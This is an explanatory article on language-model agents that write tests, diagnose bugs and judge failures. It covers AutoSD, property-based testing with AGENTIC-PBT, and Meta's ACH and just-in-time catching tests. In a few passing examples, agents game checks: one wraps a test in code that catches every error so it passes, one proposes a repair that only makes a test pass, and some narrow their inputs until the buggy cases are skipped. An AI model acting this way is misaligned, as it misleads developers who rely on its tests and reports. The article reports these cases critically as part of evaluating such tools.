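# Language-model agents that write tests, diagnose errors and check hypotheses

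## What verification agents do and how their verdicts are scored

A verification agent is a language model that uses tools to check whether an output, system or claim is right, for example by running code, reading logs or querying data. A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. In *Large Language Model-Based Agents for Software Engineering*, a survey of 106 papers, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish agents by their use of feedback, since an agent acts on its surroundings, takes in the result and acts again. So a model that only reads a sorting function and declares it correct is not an agent, but it would be if it wrote a few test lists, ran the function on them and chose its next test based on the output.

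Verification agents write tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the result with the expected one. They also look for the cause of a failure that someone has already noticed, and they check hypotheses about a program, another AI system or a scientific question, such as whether a drug lowers blood pressure. The checked system is the program, AI system or claim that the agent examines.

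One reason to build verification agents is that developers using AI can produce more code than people can review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it is merged.) By April 2026 the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

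The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that humans reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted by contributor. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites earlier work in which automated agents did a substantial part of the review of AI-written changes. When the reviewer is also a model, it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

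### One loop for three jobs

The procedure behind all three jobs is older than language models. In the textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller recommends that programmers treat a failing program like a natural phenomenon and keep a logbook. Each round has five entries: a hypothesis that tentatively explains everything seen so far, a prediction of what else should happen if the hypothesis is true, an experiment, an observation and a conclusion.

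His example is a small program that should sort numbers but, given 11 and 14, prints 0 and 11. The first hypothesis is that the sorting routine is at fault. If so, the list should still be correct when the routine starts, with two entries, 11 and 14. A debugger, a tool that halts a running program and displays its stored values, shows three entries instead, 11, 14 and 0. The data were wrong before any sorting began, which rules out this hypothesis. The next is that the list's wrong length, 3 instead of 2, causes the failure. If so, changing the length to 2 by hand should produce the right output, and it does. One more round of testing traces the 3 to the line that starts the routine, which passes on a count that is one too high. Correcting that line fixes the program.

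Each of the three jobs uses some or all of this loop. A test consists of a prediction and an experiment that checks it. To diagnose an error, an agent runs the loop several times, using each conclusion to form the next hypothesis. When someone asks an agent to check a hypothesis, that person has already supplied the first step, and the agent has to find an experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

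In *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023), Kang, Yoo and colleagues used a language model to run the loop in a system called AutoSD. In his lecture slides, *Automation and Agentic AI*, Yoo describes AutoSD as his group's first agentic tool, built before they thought of it as one. AutoSD starts from a faulty function and a test that fails. In one run, the function had to decide whether a number is the sum of four positive even numbers. The smallest such number is 8, but the function accepted only even numbers greater than 8. AutoSD's log of the run, slightly condensed, follows.

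| Hypothesis | Prediction | Experiment | Observation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function takes 8 for an odd number | The check for evenness gives "false" | Halt at that line and print the check | True | Rejected |
| The function treats 8 as too small | The check `n>8` gives "false" | Halt at that line and print the check | False | Supported |
| The check should read `n>=8` | The failing test will pass after the change | Edit the line and rerun the test | No error | Supported, debugging done |

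The model wrote every column except the fourth, which held observations from the debugger and the test run. To measure how much these observations matter, Kang and colleagues also ran the system with observations generated by the model. They used 200 small Python bugs, which they had made by altering correct solutions until exactly one test failed. The system produced a repair that passed all tests in 73% of runs with real observations and 63% with generated ones.

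The effect on the model's confidence was larger. AutoSD can end a run by declaring that it has finished debugging. Runs that ended this way were 12.4 percentage points more likely to yield a passing repair when the observations were real, but 11 points less likely when they were imagined. These results come from one 2023 model on very small programs, so the effect sizes probably don't carry over to current systems. But they are a clean example of a model's claim to be finished being informative only because the observations came from outside the model.

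The loop did not make the model much better at repairing bugs. On two collections of real Java bugs, AutoSD correctly fixed 76 and 113, while the same model fixed 87 and 110 when Kang and colleagues simply asked it for a fix. But the loop also produced a log that a person could inspect. Twenty participants judged whether proposed repairs were right, and they did better with the log on five of six real-world bugs. This is weak evidence, because each comparison had only about five people on each side.

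### The oracle problem

UCSD's course notes *CSE 15L, Spring 2010* warn students that "The program printed 42" is an observation, while "The program worked" is an interpretation. Running a program shows what it does. A verdict also requires something that specifies what the program *should* do, which testers call an oracle. In the AutoSD run, the oracle was the failing test, in which someone had specified that the answer for 8 must be "true". The debugger could not have revealed that by printing values.

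*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as telling correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate it with a function that recognises leap years and returns "false" for 1900. Checking that answer requires a rule from outside the program: years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. Anyone can look up that rule, but for most software nobody has written down the rules in full. Zeller noted that an automatic oracle would need an external specification, assumed that programmers wouldn't have one in usable form, and concluded that the method still needed a human, a role that verification agents often give to a language model.

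A model that reads the code to work out the right answer may instead report what the code does. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) asked a model to classify assertions, which are statements of what a program should return, as right or wrong. The model recognised correct assertions less reliably when the code it saw contained a bug. In one case it rejected a correct assertion because the method "is expected to return -2", a value it had taken from the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with the wrong expectation passes on the faulty code, so it scores well in an evaluation that counts passing tests and the lines they reach.

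Oracles differ in how much they leave to a model's judgement. From least to most, the common ones are:

1. A crash. The program stops with an error, and nobody needs an opinion on whether that is wrong. But a function that returns "true" for 1900 doesn't crash, so this oracle misses most wrong answers.
2. A reference answer. A trusted table or a second program supplies the right value, and the computer compares the two. Judgement creeps in when a model writes the reference too. Some systems let a model write several versions of a program and take their agreement as the right answer, which Mughal and Bilal class as the least independent kind of reference.
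3. A documented property. The documentation states a rule, and the model turns the rule into a check that a computer can run. The rule comes from outside, and the reading of it from the model. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave models written requirements and no code. The resulting oracles agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program, which is what one wants if the program has a bug.
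4. A statistical test. Many AI systems give different answers to the same input, so that correctness becomes "distributional rather than point-valued", as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) puts it. The tester runs the system many times and asks whether chance could explain the pattern. The calculation itself leaves no room for opinion. But *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) describes such verdicts as aggregates of verdicts on single runs, and a model may well supply those, or choose what to measure.
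5. A person. On paper a person's verdict depends on no model at all. In practice the person often reads a report that the agent wrote. In the AutoSD study, the participants who misjudged one of the twelve repairs had accepted the system's reasoning without much scrutiny.
6. An LLM judge. A language model reads the output and gives the verdict without running anything.

The order is rough, and one could argue for putting the person first. Mughal and Bilal also object to treating "LLM judge" as a single level of trust, because the term describes how a verdict is produced but not what it is based on. If a judge compares an output with a written rule, others can check the verdict against that rule, whereas a judge that relies on what it learned in training gives them nothing to check and can be wrong without any sign of it. This objection seems right, though as they say themselves, it is an argument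 about which verdicts one can defend and not a measurement of error rates.

In 65 of the 83 reviewed studies, the model wrote a check that another mechanism carried out, and in 16 the model was the judge. Just over half of the studies used no specification. To evaluate the oracle, 52 studies compared it with one already known to be good, while only 13 planted faults to see whether it would catch them. A check can closely resemble a good one and still be too loose to catch anything. Overly loose checks were the second most commonly reported correctness problem, after invented behaviour.

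### False alarms, precision and recall

Scoring a verification agent requires a correct verdict, or ground truth, established independently of the agent. Barr and colleagues concede that nobody has complete ground truth outside trivial cases. Researchers therefore plant faults, use old bugs with known fixes, or have people label a sample.

When ground truth is available, scorers can tell whether an agent has missed a real error or raised a false alarm by reporting an error that doesn't exist. Recall is the share of real errors that the agent reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real errors. The false-alarm rate is the share of *sound* items that the agent reports as errors, and people easily confuse it with the share of reports that are wrong.

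The two can lie very far apart. Let p be the share of items that are faulty, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Faulty items that the agent reports make up rp of all items, and sound items that it reports make up f(1 − p). So

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose an agent checks 10,000 code changes, of which 1% are faulty, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It reports 90 of the 100 faulty changes and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 15% of its 585 reports are right. A developer who opens them one by one will find five or six false alarms for each real fault, and will probably stop reading them.

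Raising recall to 100% increases precision only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% increases it to 65%. When faults are rare, a second check that removes false reports therefore improves precision far more than finding more of the faults does. The formula also gives a reason to distrust precision figures from benchmarks in which half the items are faulty, because the same agent, with its original recall and false-alarm rate, would score 95% on them.

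Mughal and Bilal give real counts from using a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to screen 2,245 publications for their review. Here a relevant publication takes the place of a fault. The model kept 178 publications. Two people who did not know its choices judged 114 of these relevant, a precision of 64%. They also checked 207 of the 2,067 publications the model had rejected and found one that belonged in the review. Those counts give a recall of 114 out of 115, or 99.1%, which is the figure Mughal and Bilal report.

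But the two people had checked only a tenth of the publications the model rejected. Mughal and Bilal project about nine more misses among the rest, which would lower recall to about 92%. Their margin of error runs from zero to about 50 more misses, which puts recall between roughly 70% and 99%. Establishing precision required reading only the 178 publications the model had kept, but measuring recall exactly would have required reading the other 1,860 as well.

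## An agent that looks for bugs in software libraries with property-based tests

To test a sorting function, a programmer would normally pick a list, such as [3, 1, 2], and write down the right answer, [1, 2, 3]. That covers one list, and a programmer who never thought about repeated numbers probably won't test them either. A property-based test instead checks a general rule on many inputs that a computer generates. In Python, programmers can write one with the library Hypothesis:

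```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
```

The line starting with `@given` contains the generator, which by default draws 100 lists of integers, including empty lists and lists with negative or repeated numbers. The last line is the oracle, which here accepts an output only if no number is larger than the next one. When an output fails, Hypothesis shrinks the input by trying smaller lists and keeping the smallest that still fails, so a developer has to make sense of two or three numbers instead of fifty.

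Such a test checks a claim about a program f, where pre(x) means that x is a valid input and P is the property:

for all x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

Nobody can try every x, so a hundred passes only make the claim more plausible, while a single counterexample refutes it. But the counterexample reveals a bug only if x was a valid input and the program was supposed to satisfy P; otherwise it is usually a false alarm.

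A correct sorting function always returns ordered output, but a test that checks only the order is a partial oracle because it accepts some wrong outputs. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a faulty quicksort. Quicksort picks one element, sorts the smaller and larger elements separately, and joins the parts. The faulty version omits any other elements equal to the chosen one, so it turns [0, 0] into [0], which passes the test because it is in order. A function that always returns an empty list would also pass. To catch these bugs, the oracle must also check that the output contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

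### From documentation to bug report

Finding good properties takes time and knowledge of the program, which is one reason programmers use property-based tests less than ordinary ones. A language model can read the documentation and propose properties. PROPTEST-AI, which Vikram and colleagues built in 2023, gives a model the documentation of one Python function, asks for up to five properties, and then asks for tests of them. It doesn't run the tests itself. In an evaluation, 42% of the tests written with the best model and prompt ran without error and passed.

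AGENTIC-PBT also runs its tests and revises them. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, wrote it as a long prompt for Claude Code, an agent that can edit files and run commands. The prompt has six steps:

1. Work out whether the target is a file, a module or a single function.
2. Read its code and documentation.
3. Propose properties, but only ones that the code claims to have in its documentation, in comments or through the way other code uses it.
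4. Write Hypothesis tests. The generator should draw only inputs that the code expects, even if it then misses some of them.
5. Run the tests and triage each failure. Does it happen again in a separate script? Would real callers pass this input? Does the code claim the property, and would the failure affect users? If the agent decides that it is a false alarm, it revises the test and tries again.
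6. Report what remains, with the failing test, the shrunken input, a script that reproduces the failure and, if possible, a repair.

Running the program produces the failures, but the model decides what to test, which inputs are valid and whether a failure is a bug. It also has to check that passing tests can detect bugs. In one run a test passed only because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. When the agent noticed this and removed the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

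Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing* describes a run on `numpy.random.wald`, a function in the numerical library NumPy. It draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, whose values are all positive. The agent read the documentation, searched NumPy's own tests for uses of the function and noted that its two parameters, mean and scale, must be greater than zero. It then proposed several properties, including that every output is positive and that none is infinite.

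For the positivity test, the agent let both parameters range from a ten-billionth to a million. Hypothesis found a failure at a mean of 265,150 and a scale of about 0.004. The agent ran a short script with these values, and two of the ten numbers the script drew were exactly zero. In an earlier run with means of 100 million or more, the function had returned negative numbers.

The bug was real, but the agent proposed the wrong repair, which was to replace any zero or negative result with a tiny positive number. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues explain in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that the cause was "catastrophic cancellation", in which subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error. They rewrote the formula, and NumPy adopted a version whose relative error is smaller by nearly ten orders of magnitude. The agent's repair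 would have made the test pass without making the calculation more accurate, because the test is also a partial oracle that checks only whether every output is positive.

### How many reports were right

In their first study, Maaz and colleagues ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 Python packages. They chose 30 of the packages by hand and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent wrote 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each.

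To estimate how many reports were right, the researchers had Opus 4.1 score them all, set aside the lowest-scoring fifth and drew 50 at random from the rest. Two of the researchers judged each of these and settled disagreements by discussion. They found 28 of the 50 to be real bugs, a precision of 56%, and would have sent 16 to the packages' maintainers.

The 56% therefore applies only to the better-scoring four fifths of the reports. Precision over all 984 reports would be about 45% if everything in the lowest fifth were a false alarm, and about 65% if everything there were real. The margin of error is also wide, from 42% to 70%, because the sample had only 50 reports. The later post describes these 50 as "manually selected", and if they were not drawn at random, that margin of error is not valid.

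Before discussion, the two judges agreed only weakly, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges had built the agent and were not experts on most of these packages.

Maaz and colleagues then wrote a better scoring guide and had Opus 4.1 apply it to every report. Of the 21 reports with full marks, 18 described real bugs. A model can apparently pick out a small set of good reports, but that set leaves out most of the real bugs. Going by the sample, the top four fifths of the reports should contain about 440 of them.

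The maintainers' judgement is more independent, but the researchers sent them only five reports, chosen as particularly interesting. Maintainers accepted repairs for three, and no decision was recorded on the repair for a fourth. The maintainers of python-dateutil, a library for dates, rejected the fifth report. The agent had tested whether Easter always falls on a Sunday, and found that the library's Julian-calendar setting returned 19 April, a Friday, for 2480.

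The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, because the calendars differ. In 2480 the Julian calendar is 16 days behind the Gregorian, so 19 April in the Julian calendar is 5 May in the Gregorian, which is a Sunday. The agent had printed 5 May as the library's answer for Orthodox Easter, but reported it as another error because, it said, Easter can't fall after 25 April. Running the code could not correct the mistake, because it was in the property being tested.

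Maaz and colleagues added much more human checking for later bug reports. They paid three experts to review the high-priority candidates, with about an hour of review per bug, and dropped any bug that one of the three was unsure about. They then checked the remaining bugs themselves. This checking presumably costs much more than the $5.56 for writing a report.

### Ten programs, most of them outside Python

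Python functions are easy to test because a test can call them directly. Databases and compilers are harder because they take text in their own languages, and most random text is invalid. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried AGENTIC-PBT on ten programs: two each of databases, compilers, deep learning libraries, system programs and engines that serve language models. Where necessary, they supplied a harness, which is code that starts the program and returns its output. The model, mainly Claude Opus 5, wrote all the generators and oracles.

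Three kinds of oracle account for about 95% of the tests. This figure is an estimate from 500 tests that one language model labelled. A model from another company relabelled 100 of them and agreed on the kind of oracle for 82.

| Oracle | What it compares | Example | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | One output with a condition, or with a value that the test computes | The run times that the job scheduler cronie lists must match its manual | 54% |
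| Metamorphic | Outputs for two inputs that differ in a known way | The schedules `@weekly` and `0 0 * * 0` must mean the same | 21% |
| Differential | The output with that of an independent implementation | Two functions of the database PostgreSQL must agree on the same rows | 19% |

These oracles depend on the language model's judgement to different degrees. For the cronie test, the agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual. According to the manual, `*/2` in the weekday field selects every second day from Sunday, so a job should run on Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday, but cronie also listed midnight on a Monday. If the agent had misread the manual, the test would have failed in the same way, and only someone who checked the manual could have told the difference. In this case the agent was right, and the maintainers confirmed all 13 reports about cronie.

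In the PostgreSQL test, the agent claimed only that two functions should agree, so it didn't have to predict any value. `nth_value` returns the value at a given position in a range of rows, and `array_agg` lists all the values in that range. For one arrangement of tied rows, `nth_value` returned nothing although `array_agg` listed a value at that position.

Some properties are hard to check because the program doesn't reveal the relevant behaviour. Cronie, for example, doesn't print whether it has read a line as a setting or as a job. But it allows at most 1,000 settings, so the agent wrote 1,000 settings followed by the line in question. An error meant that cronie had read the line as a setting.

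Naziri and colleagues filed 180 bug reports. Someone else had already reported 44 of these bugs, but only after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned of them from those earlier reports. Of the other 136, maintainers had confirmed 65, including 23 that they had fixed, and rejected 3. The remaining 68 were pending.

Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the 68 reports they had decided on, a precision of 96%. Precision over all reports would be 48% if they rejected every pending report and 98% if they confirmed every one. The pending reports may well differ from the decided ones. Databases account for 26 of the pending reports, and maintainers may answer first where a bug is easiest to confirm.

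Even a final figure would also reflect the steps that followed the agent's work. The agent's tests ran for another hour per feature on new inputs. Another language-model agent then discarded the failures it took for false alarms, and the researchers read and reproduced every remaining bug before reporting it. Nobody reviewed the discarded failures, so some may have been real bugs.

Naziri and colleagues also judged a separate sample of failures without this filtering. They ran PROPTEST-AI on the same programs, also with Opus 5, and picked 30 failures at random from each system. Nine of the AGENTIC-PBT failures were real errors, compared with four of the PROPTEST-AI failures. Even after an agent had run and revised its tests, most of their failures were false alarms, so the filtering must account for much of the low rejection rate.

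The samples are too small to establish that the two systems differ. Extrapolating from them to all distinct failures gives estimates of about 190 real errors among 627 for AGENTIC-PBT and 170 among 1,298 for PROPTEST-AI. If these estimates are roughly right, running and revising the tests mainly removed false alarms and did not uncover many more bugs.

### Comparison with specialised fuzzers

Compilers and databases already have fuzzers, tools that run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and mostly check for crashes. Naziri and colleagues ran several of these fuzzers and the agent's tests for 12 hours each and measured branch coverage, or how many of the alternative paths at a program's decision points the tests reach.

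On the compilers GCC and Clang, the agent's tests reached 73% to 79% as many branches as the fuzzer MetaMut. On PostgreSQL, they reached 85% as many as the database fuzzer SQLancer. These comparisons favour the fuzzers, which exercised the whole of each program, while the agent's tests covered 30 features of each program. On the deep learning library PyTorch, where all the tools tested the same 50 functions, the agent's tests reached 1.1 times as many branches as one specialised fuzzer and 1.4 times as many as another.

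The fuzzer MetaMut found 23 compiler crashes, and another fuzzer, GrayC, found 4. The agent's tests also found 4, none of which either fuzzer found. No tool crashed PostgreSQL. Each tool ran only once, so the exact counts may not mean much, but the fuzzers clearly produce inputs that the agent's generators don't.

The fuzzers lack an oracle for ordinary wrong answers. Of the agent's 180 reported bugs, 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The other 156 were wrong results, which a tool that detects only crashes would miss. SQLancer checks one relation, between a query and the parts it splits that query into, but it has no information about what each function should return. Naziri and colleagues suggest giving the fuzzers properties that a model extracts from the documentation, though they haven't tried it.

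### Measuring what the agents miss

Bug reports from real software can show an agent's precision but not its recall, so Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and divided the bugs into 100 problems. A language model proposed the bugs and the researchers reviewed them. Each bug had to break a documented rule and still pass the library's existing tests, and a property-based test written from the documentation had to be able to find it. The researchers gave every problem to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, and dropped or redesigned the problems in which both models found every bug.

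A program scores the agent without any judgement from a model. For each planted bug, it runs every test once with all the bugs in place and again with only that bug removed. If a test fails the first time and passes the second, the agent has found the bug. A test with a wrong expectation fails both times, so it neither raises nor lowers recall. An agent could therefore score well and still give developers many false alarms.

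When the prompt told agents to write property-based tests, average recall across the nine models ranged from 42% to 83%. Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, and the newer Opus 4.8 reached 81%, which is not a statistically clear difference. These figures don't apply to ordinary bugs, because the benchmark leaves out easy problems, which makes it harder than everyday software, and includes only bugs that property-based tests can find, which makes it easier.

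For some models, the instructions mattered more than the choice of model. When the prompt only asked for a failing test, Opus 4.8 found 39% of the bugs. It usually wrote two tests and stopped once it had exposed one bug. Telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation raised the share of bugs found to 81%, and further advice on which properties to look for added essentially nothing.

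The researchers also classified 160 cases in which a property-based test file had missed a bug. In 31% of them, the agent had told Hypothesis to skip the inputs that trigger the bug. For instance, one test for a bug involving duplicate values discarded every case in which two values were equal. In another 31%, the generator's range was wrong.

AGENTIC-PBT's instructions could encourage the same mistake. They tell the agent to err on the side of too narrow a range of inputs, and to narrow it further after a false alarm. That should raise precision, but it can hide real bugs. Naziri and colleagues saw this happen in PyTorch, where the agent reported a failure for one kind of call and then left that kind of call out of its final test.

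Different models and prompts miss different bugs. Jing and colleagues pooled the tests from 16 combinations, eight models with two prompts each, and counted a bug as found if at least one combination caught it in two of its three runs. Together, the combinations found 363 of the 365 bugs (99.5%). The best single combination found 86.8% by the same measure, so this is a fairer comparison than the average recall of 83%. Much of the gain was possible with a single model. Adding Sonnet 4.6's tests from the open-ended prompt to those from the property-based one brought the total to 95.1%. Pooling also adds together the false alarms from all the combinations, which this measure doesn't count.

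One of the two remaining bugs is in bidict, a library for dictionaries that work in both directions. The bug makes a dictionary lose its contents when a program merges another one into it. About 70% of random inputs expose the bug in tests that perform such a merge, but the agents rarely tried one.

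## Tests written for each code change at Meta

Jing and colleagues planted bugs to score agents. Programmers also plant bugs to find weaknesses in their own tests, which is called mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault, such as `<` changed to `<=`. It then runs the program's tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. If a mutant survives all the tests, a real fault of the same kind would probably go unnoticed, so the programmer should write another test.

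Traditional tools insert faults by fixed rules and produce many mutants, whether or not the faults would do much harm. Some mutants look different from the original code but do exactly the same thing. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, and no algorithm can recognise all of them.

Meta, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has a language model make the mutants. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) describe its system ACH (Automated Compliance Hardener) in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*. ACH starts from a written description of a concern. In the deployment they report, the concern was privacy, and the descriptions came from privacy faults that had turned up during development. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, then does three jobs:

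1. Make a fault. The model receives a class (a unit of code that groups related functions) and its tests, and rewrites the class with bugs similar to the earlier one. ACH keeps the mutant only if it passes all the existing tests, since those tests would already catch any other.
2. Check that the fault is real. The model compares the two versions and answers whether they always do the same thing. ACH drops the mutant if the answer is yes or unclear.
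3. Write a test. The model writes tests for the class, and ACH runs them to make sure that they pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

In the last two months of 2024, ACH processed 10,795 classes. It produced 9,095 mutants that passed the existing tests, kept 4,660 of them as real faults, and generated 571 new tests. ACH killed only about one in eight of the mutants it had kept, although Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) credits language models with removing the barriers to large-scale mutation testing.

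ACH still did much better than TestGen-LLM, an earlier Meta system that asks a model to write tests for lines that no existing test reaches. TestGen-LLM wrote tests for 32% of the classes and ACH for 5.3%, but TestGen-LLM's tests killed only about 2% of the mutants. Nearly half of ACH's tests reached no new line, so a system that kept only tests that did would have discarded them.

To assess the second job, Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand and found that the model had identified only 47% of the equivalent ones. In 93 of the 381, the model had changed no code and had only added a comment, such as "Introduce a bug by not checking if the user is inactivated". Comments have no effect on a program, but when the same model later compared the versions, it apparently often misclassified the comment as a bug. Foster and colleagues then removed the added comments and used an ordinary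 text comparison to find the mutants that were now identical to the original. This raised recall from 47% to 96% and precision from 79% to 95%.

Engineers at WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of ACH's tests and accepted 73%. Of the tests they scored, they rated only 36% as possibly or definitely related to privacy. They accepted many of the others because the tests covered a tricky case or lines of code that existing tests missed. Messenger's engineers accepted 90 of 100 tests and WhatsApp's only 50 of 91. The difference may reflect the teams' habits more than the quality of the tests.

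### Tests that should fail

Every ACH test passes on the current code, and the prompt for writing it describes that code as correct. ACH can therefore guard against later faults but can't find one that is already there. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call such tests hardening tests. They argue that research on test generation has been stuck in a "Regression Only Trap", because a generator that keeps only passing tests can never catch a bug in the change at hand. (A regression is a fault that breaks something that used to work.)

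Hardening tests can do harm if the current code is wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* planted faults in 145 pull requests from three open-source projects, choosing only faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests from the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of these tests enforced the fault, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault, and ordinary generators would have discarded those tests because they fail on the current code. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault. A programmer who fixed the fault would then see a test fail and might think the fix was wrong.

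A catching test should fail on the proposed change. The test and the change therefore can't both be added to the project as they are, so the engineer either fixes the change or discards the test. Harman and colleagues call a test "just-in-time" if it is written for a particular change after an engineer submits that change. The test only has to be ready before the first human reviewer looks at the change, and they take about eight hours as a realistic limit.

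### From a proposed change to a failing test

Meta has run a system that writes catching tests since September 2025. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe two methods. The one they call intent-aware has six steps:

1. Select risky changes. A program trained on earlier changes picks out those most likely to cause a serious failure. The system works overnight on the previous day's changes, using spare computers, so an engineer who merges a change quickly may be faster than the tests.
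2. Infer the intent. A language model reads the changed code, its title and its summary, and describes what the engineer wanted to achieve.
3. List the risks. The model describes ways in which an attempt to do this could go wrong.
4. Build mutants. For each risk, the model puts the corresponding fault into the *old* version of the code.
5. Write tests. Each test must pass on the old version and fail on a mutant.
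6. Run these tests on the new version, and keep those that fail.

Suppose an engineer rewrites the function that decides who may see a photo, intending it to make the same decisions faster. One risk is that the new code fails to exclude blocked users. The mutant is the old function without that exclusion. The model writes a test that checks whether a blocked user's request for the photo is refused. The test passes on the old function and fails on the mutant, so it can detect this fault. If it also fails on the engineer's new version, blocked users can probably see the photo.

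The tests may catch real bugs that the model didn't think of. Becker and colleagues rely on the coupling hypothesis, the idea in software testing that tests which detect simple planted faults also tend to detect many real ones.

The simpler method skips steps 2 to 4 and treats the engineer's change itself as the mutant, as if it were known to be faulty. The model writes tests that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. Becker and colleagues call this method "dodgy diff" ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change). Most changes are not faulty, so the method depends heavily on a later step to filter out false alarms.

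Both methods produce what Becker and colleagues call weak catches, tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. A weak catch is also a strong catch if the test fails because the change contains a bug. Running the test on both versions shows whether it is a weak catch. To tell whether it is also a strong catch, somebody has to know whether the engineer intended the new behavior, because engineers often change code to make the program behave differently.

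### What the comparison of 22,126 tests measured

Becker and colleagues compared the two methods with Meta's older systems, ACH and TestGen-LLM. They ran the older systems on the old version of the code for each change, without any information about the new version, and checked whether the resulting tests failed on the new version. They also counted how many of the tests that ACH had discarded during normal use, because they failed on a proposed change, passed on the old version. All the figures except those for the discarded tests come from the same set of changes.

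| Method | Tests | Weak catches | Changes with tests | Changes with a weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent-aware | 811 | 52 | 617 | 49 (7.9%) |
| Dodgy diff | 1,621 | 41 | 654 | 26 (4.0%) |
| TestGen-LLM, any passing test | 4,499 | 89 | 1,185 | 43 (3.6%) |
| TestGen-LLM, only tests that reach new lines | 1,440 | 14 | not reported | not reported |
| ACH | 754 | 6 | 322 | 5 (1.6%) |
| Tests that ACH had discarded | 13,001 | 29 | not reported | not reported |

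Across the two new methods, 3.8% of tests produced a weak catch, compared with about 0.9% for ACH and the stricter version of TestGen-LLM. Becker and colleagues base their claim of a fourfold improvement on this comparison. InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) describes the result as an increase in bugs detected, but the factor of four counts weak catches, most of which are false alarms. The improvement is only about twofold over the version of TestGen-LLM that accepts any passing test.

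The percentages in the last column also have different denominators. The intent-aware method found a weak catch for 7.9% of the 617 changes for which it produced tests (49 changes), and the looser TestGen-LLM for 3.6% of 1,185 (43 changes). Inferring the intent therefore hardly increased the number of changes with a weak catch, but TestGen-LLM needed more than five times as many tests. Inferring the intent may also have produced better catches, but Becker and colleagues don't report how many real bugs each method found.

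A weak catch does not by itself indicate a bad change. In a separate analysis of changes whose outcome was known, the intent-aware method had a catch rate of 17% for changes that reviewers had accepted and 11% for the rest. Becker and colleagues suggest that accepted changes are more often complete, so they contain more new behaviour for a test to fail on.

### Sorting out the false alarms

The description of a change often shows whether a difference in behaviour was intended. *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle* (Pradel, 2025) gives an example from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. According to its title, one change added support for a new kind of array to a function that estimates entropy. After the change, the function returned 2.5285 instead of 2.3588 for the same list of numbers. Nothing in the description called for different results, so a language model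 classified the difference as unintended, and it was a bug. Another change, meant to make a function more precise, altered only the last digits of its result, and the model classified that difference as intended.

Meta's system makes the same kind of judgement in three ways, each of which gives a weak catch a score between −1 for a likely false alarm and 1 for a likely bug:

- A set of fixed rules searches the code and the record of the test run for known patterns. If the test demands that the program call a function a certain number of times, the failure is probably a false alarm. If a value has switched from true to false although nobody touched the expression that defines it, the failure deserves a closer look.
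- Llama 3.3 70B answers yes or no to the question of whether the failure is unexpected, and the score depends on the probability it gives to that answer.
- Several models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each rate the likelihood of a bug as high, medium or low, and the system takes the median.

The rules are predictable, and an engineer can verify that a pattern is present, but not that it indicates a bug. The models can take more into account, but they are LLM judges, and they also receive the intent inferred in step 2. If that intent is wrong, the same mistake can affect both the tests and the verdicts on them.

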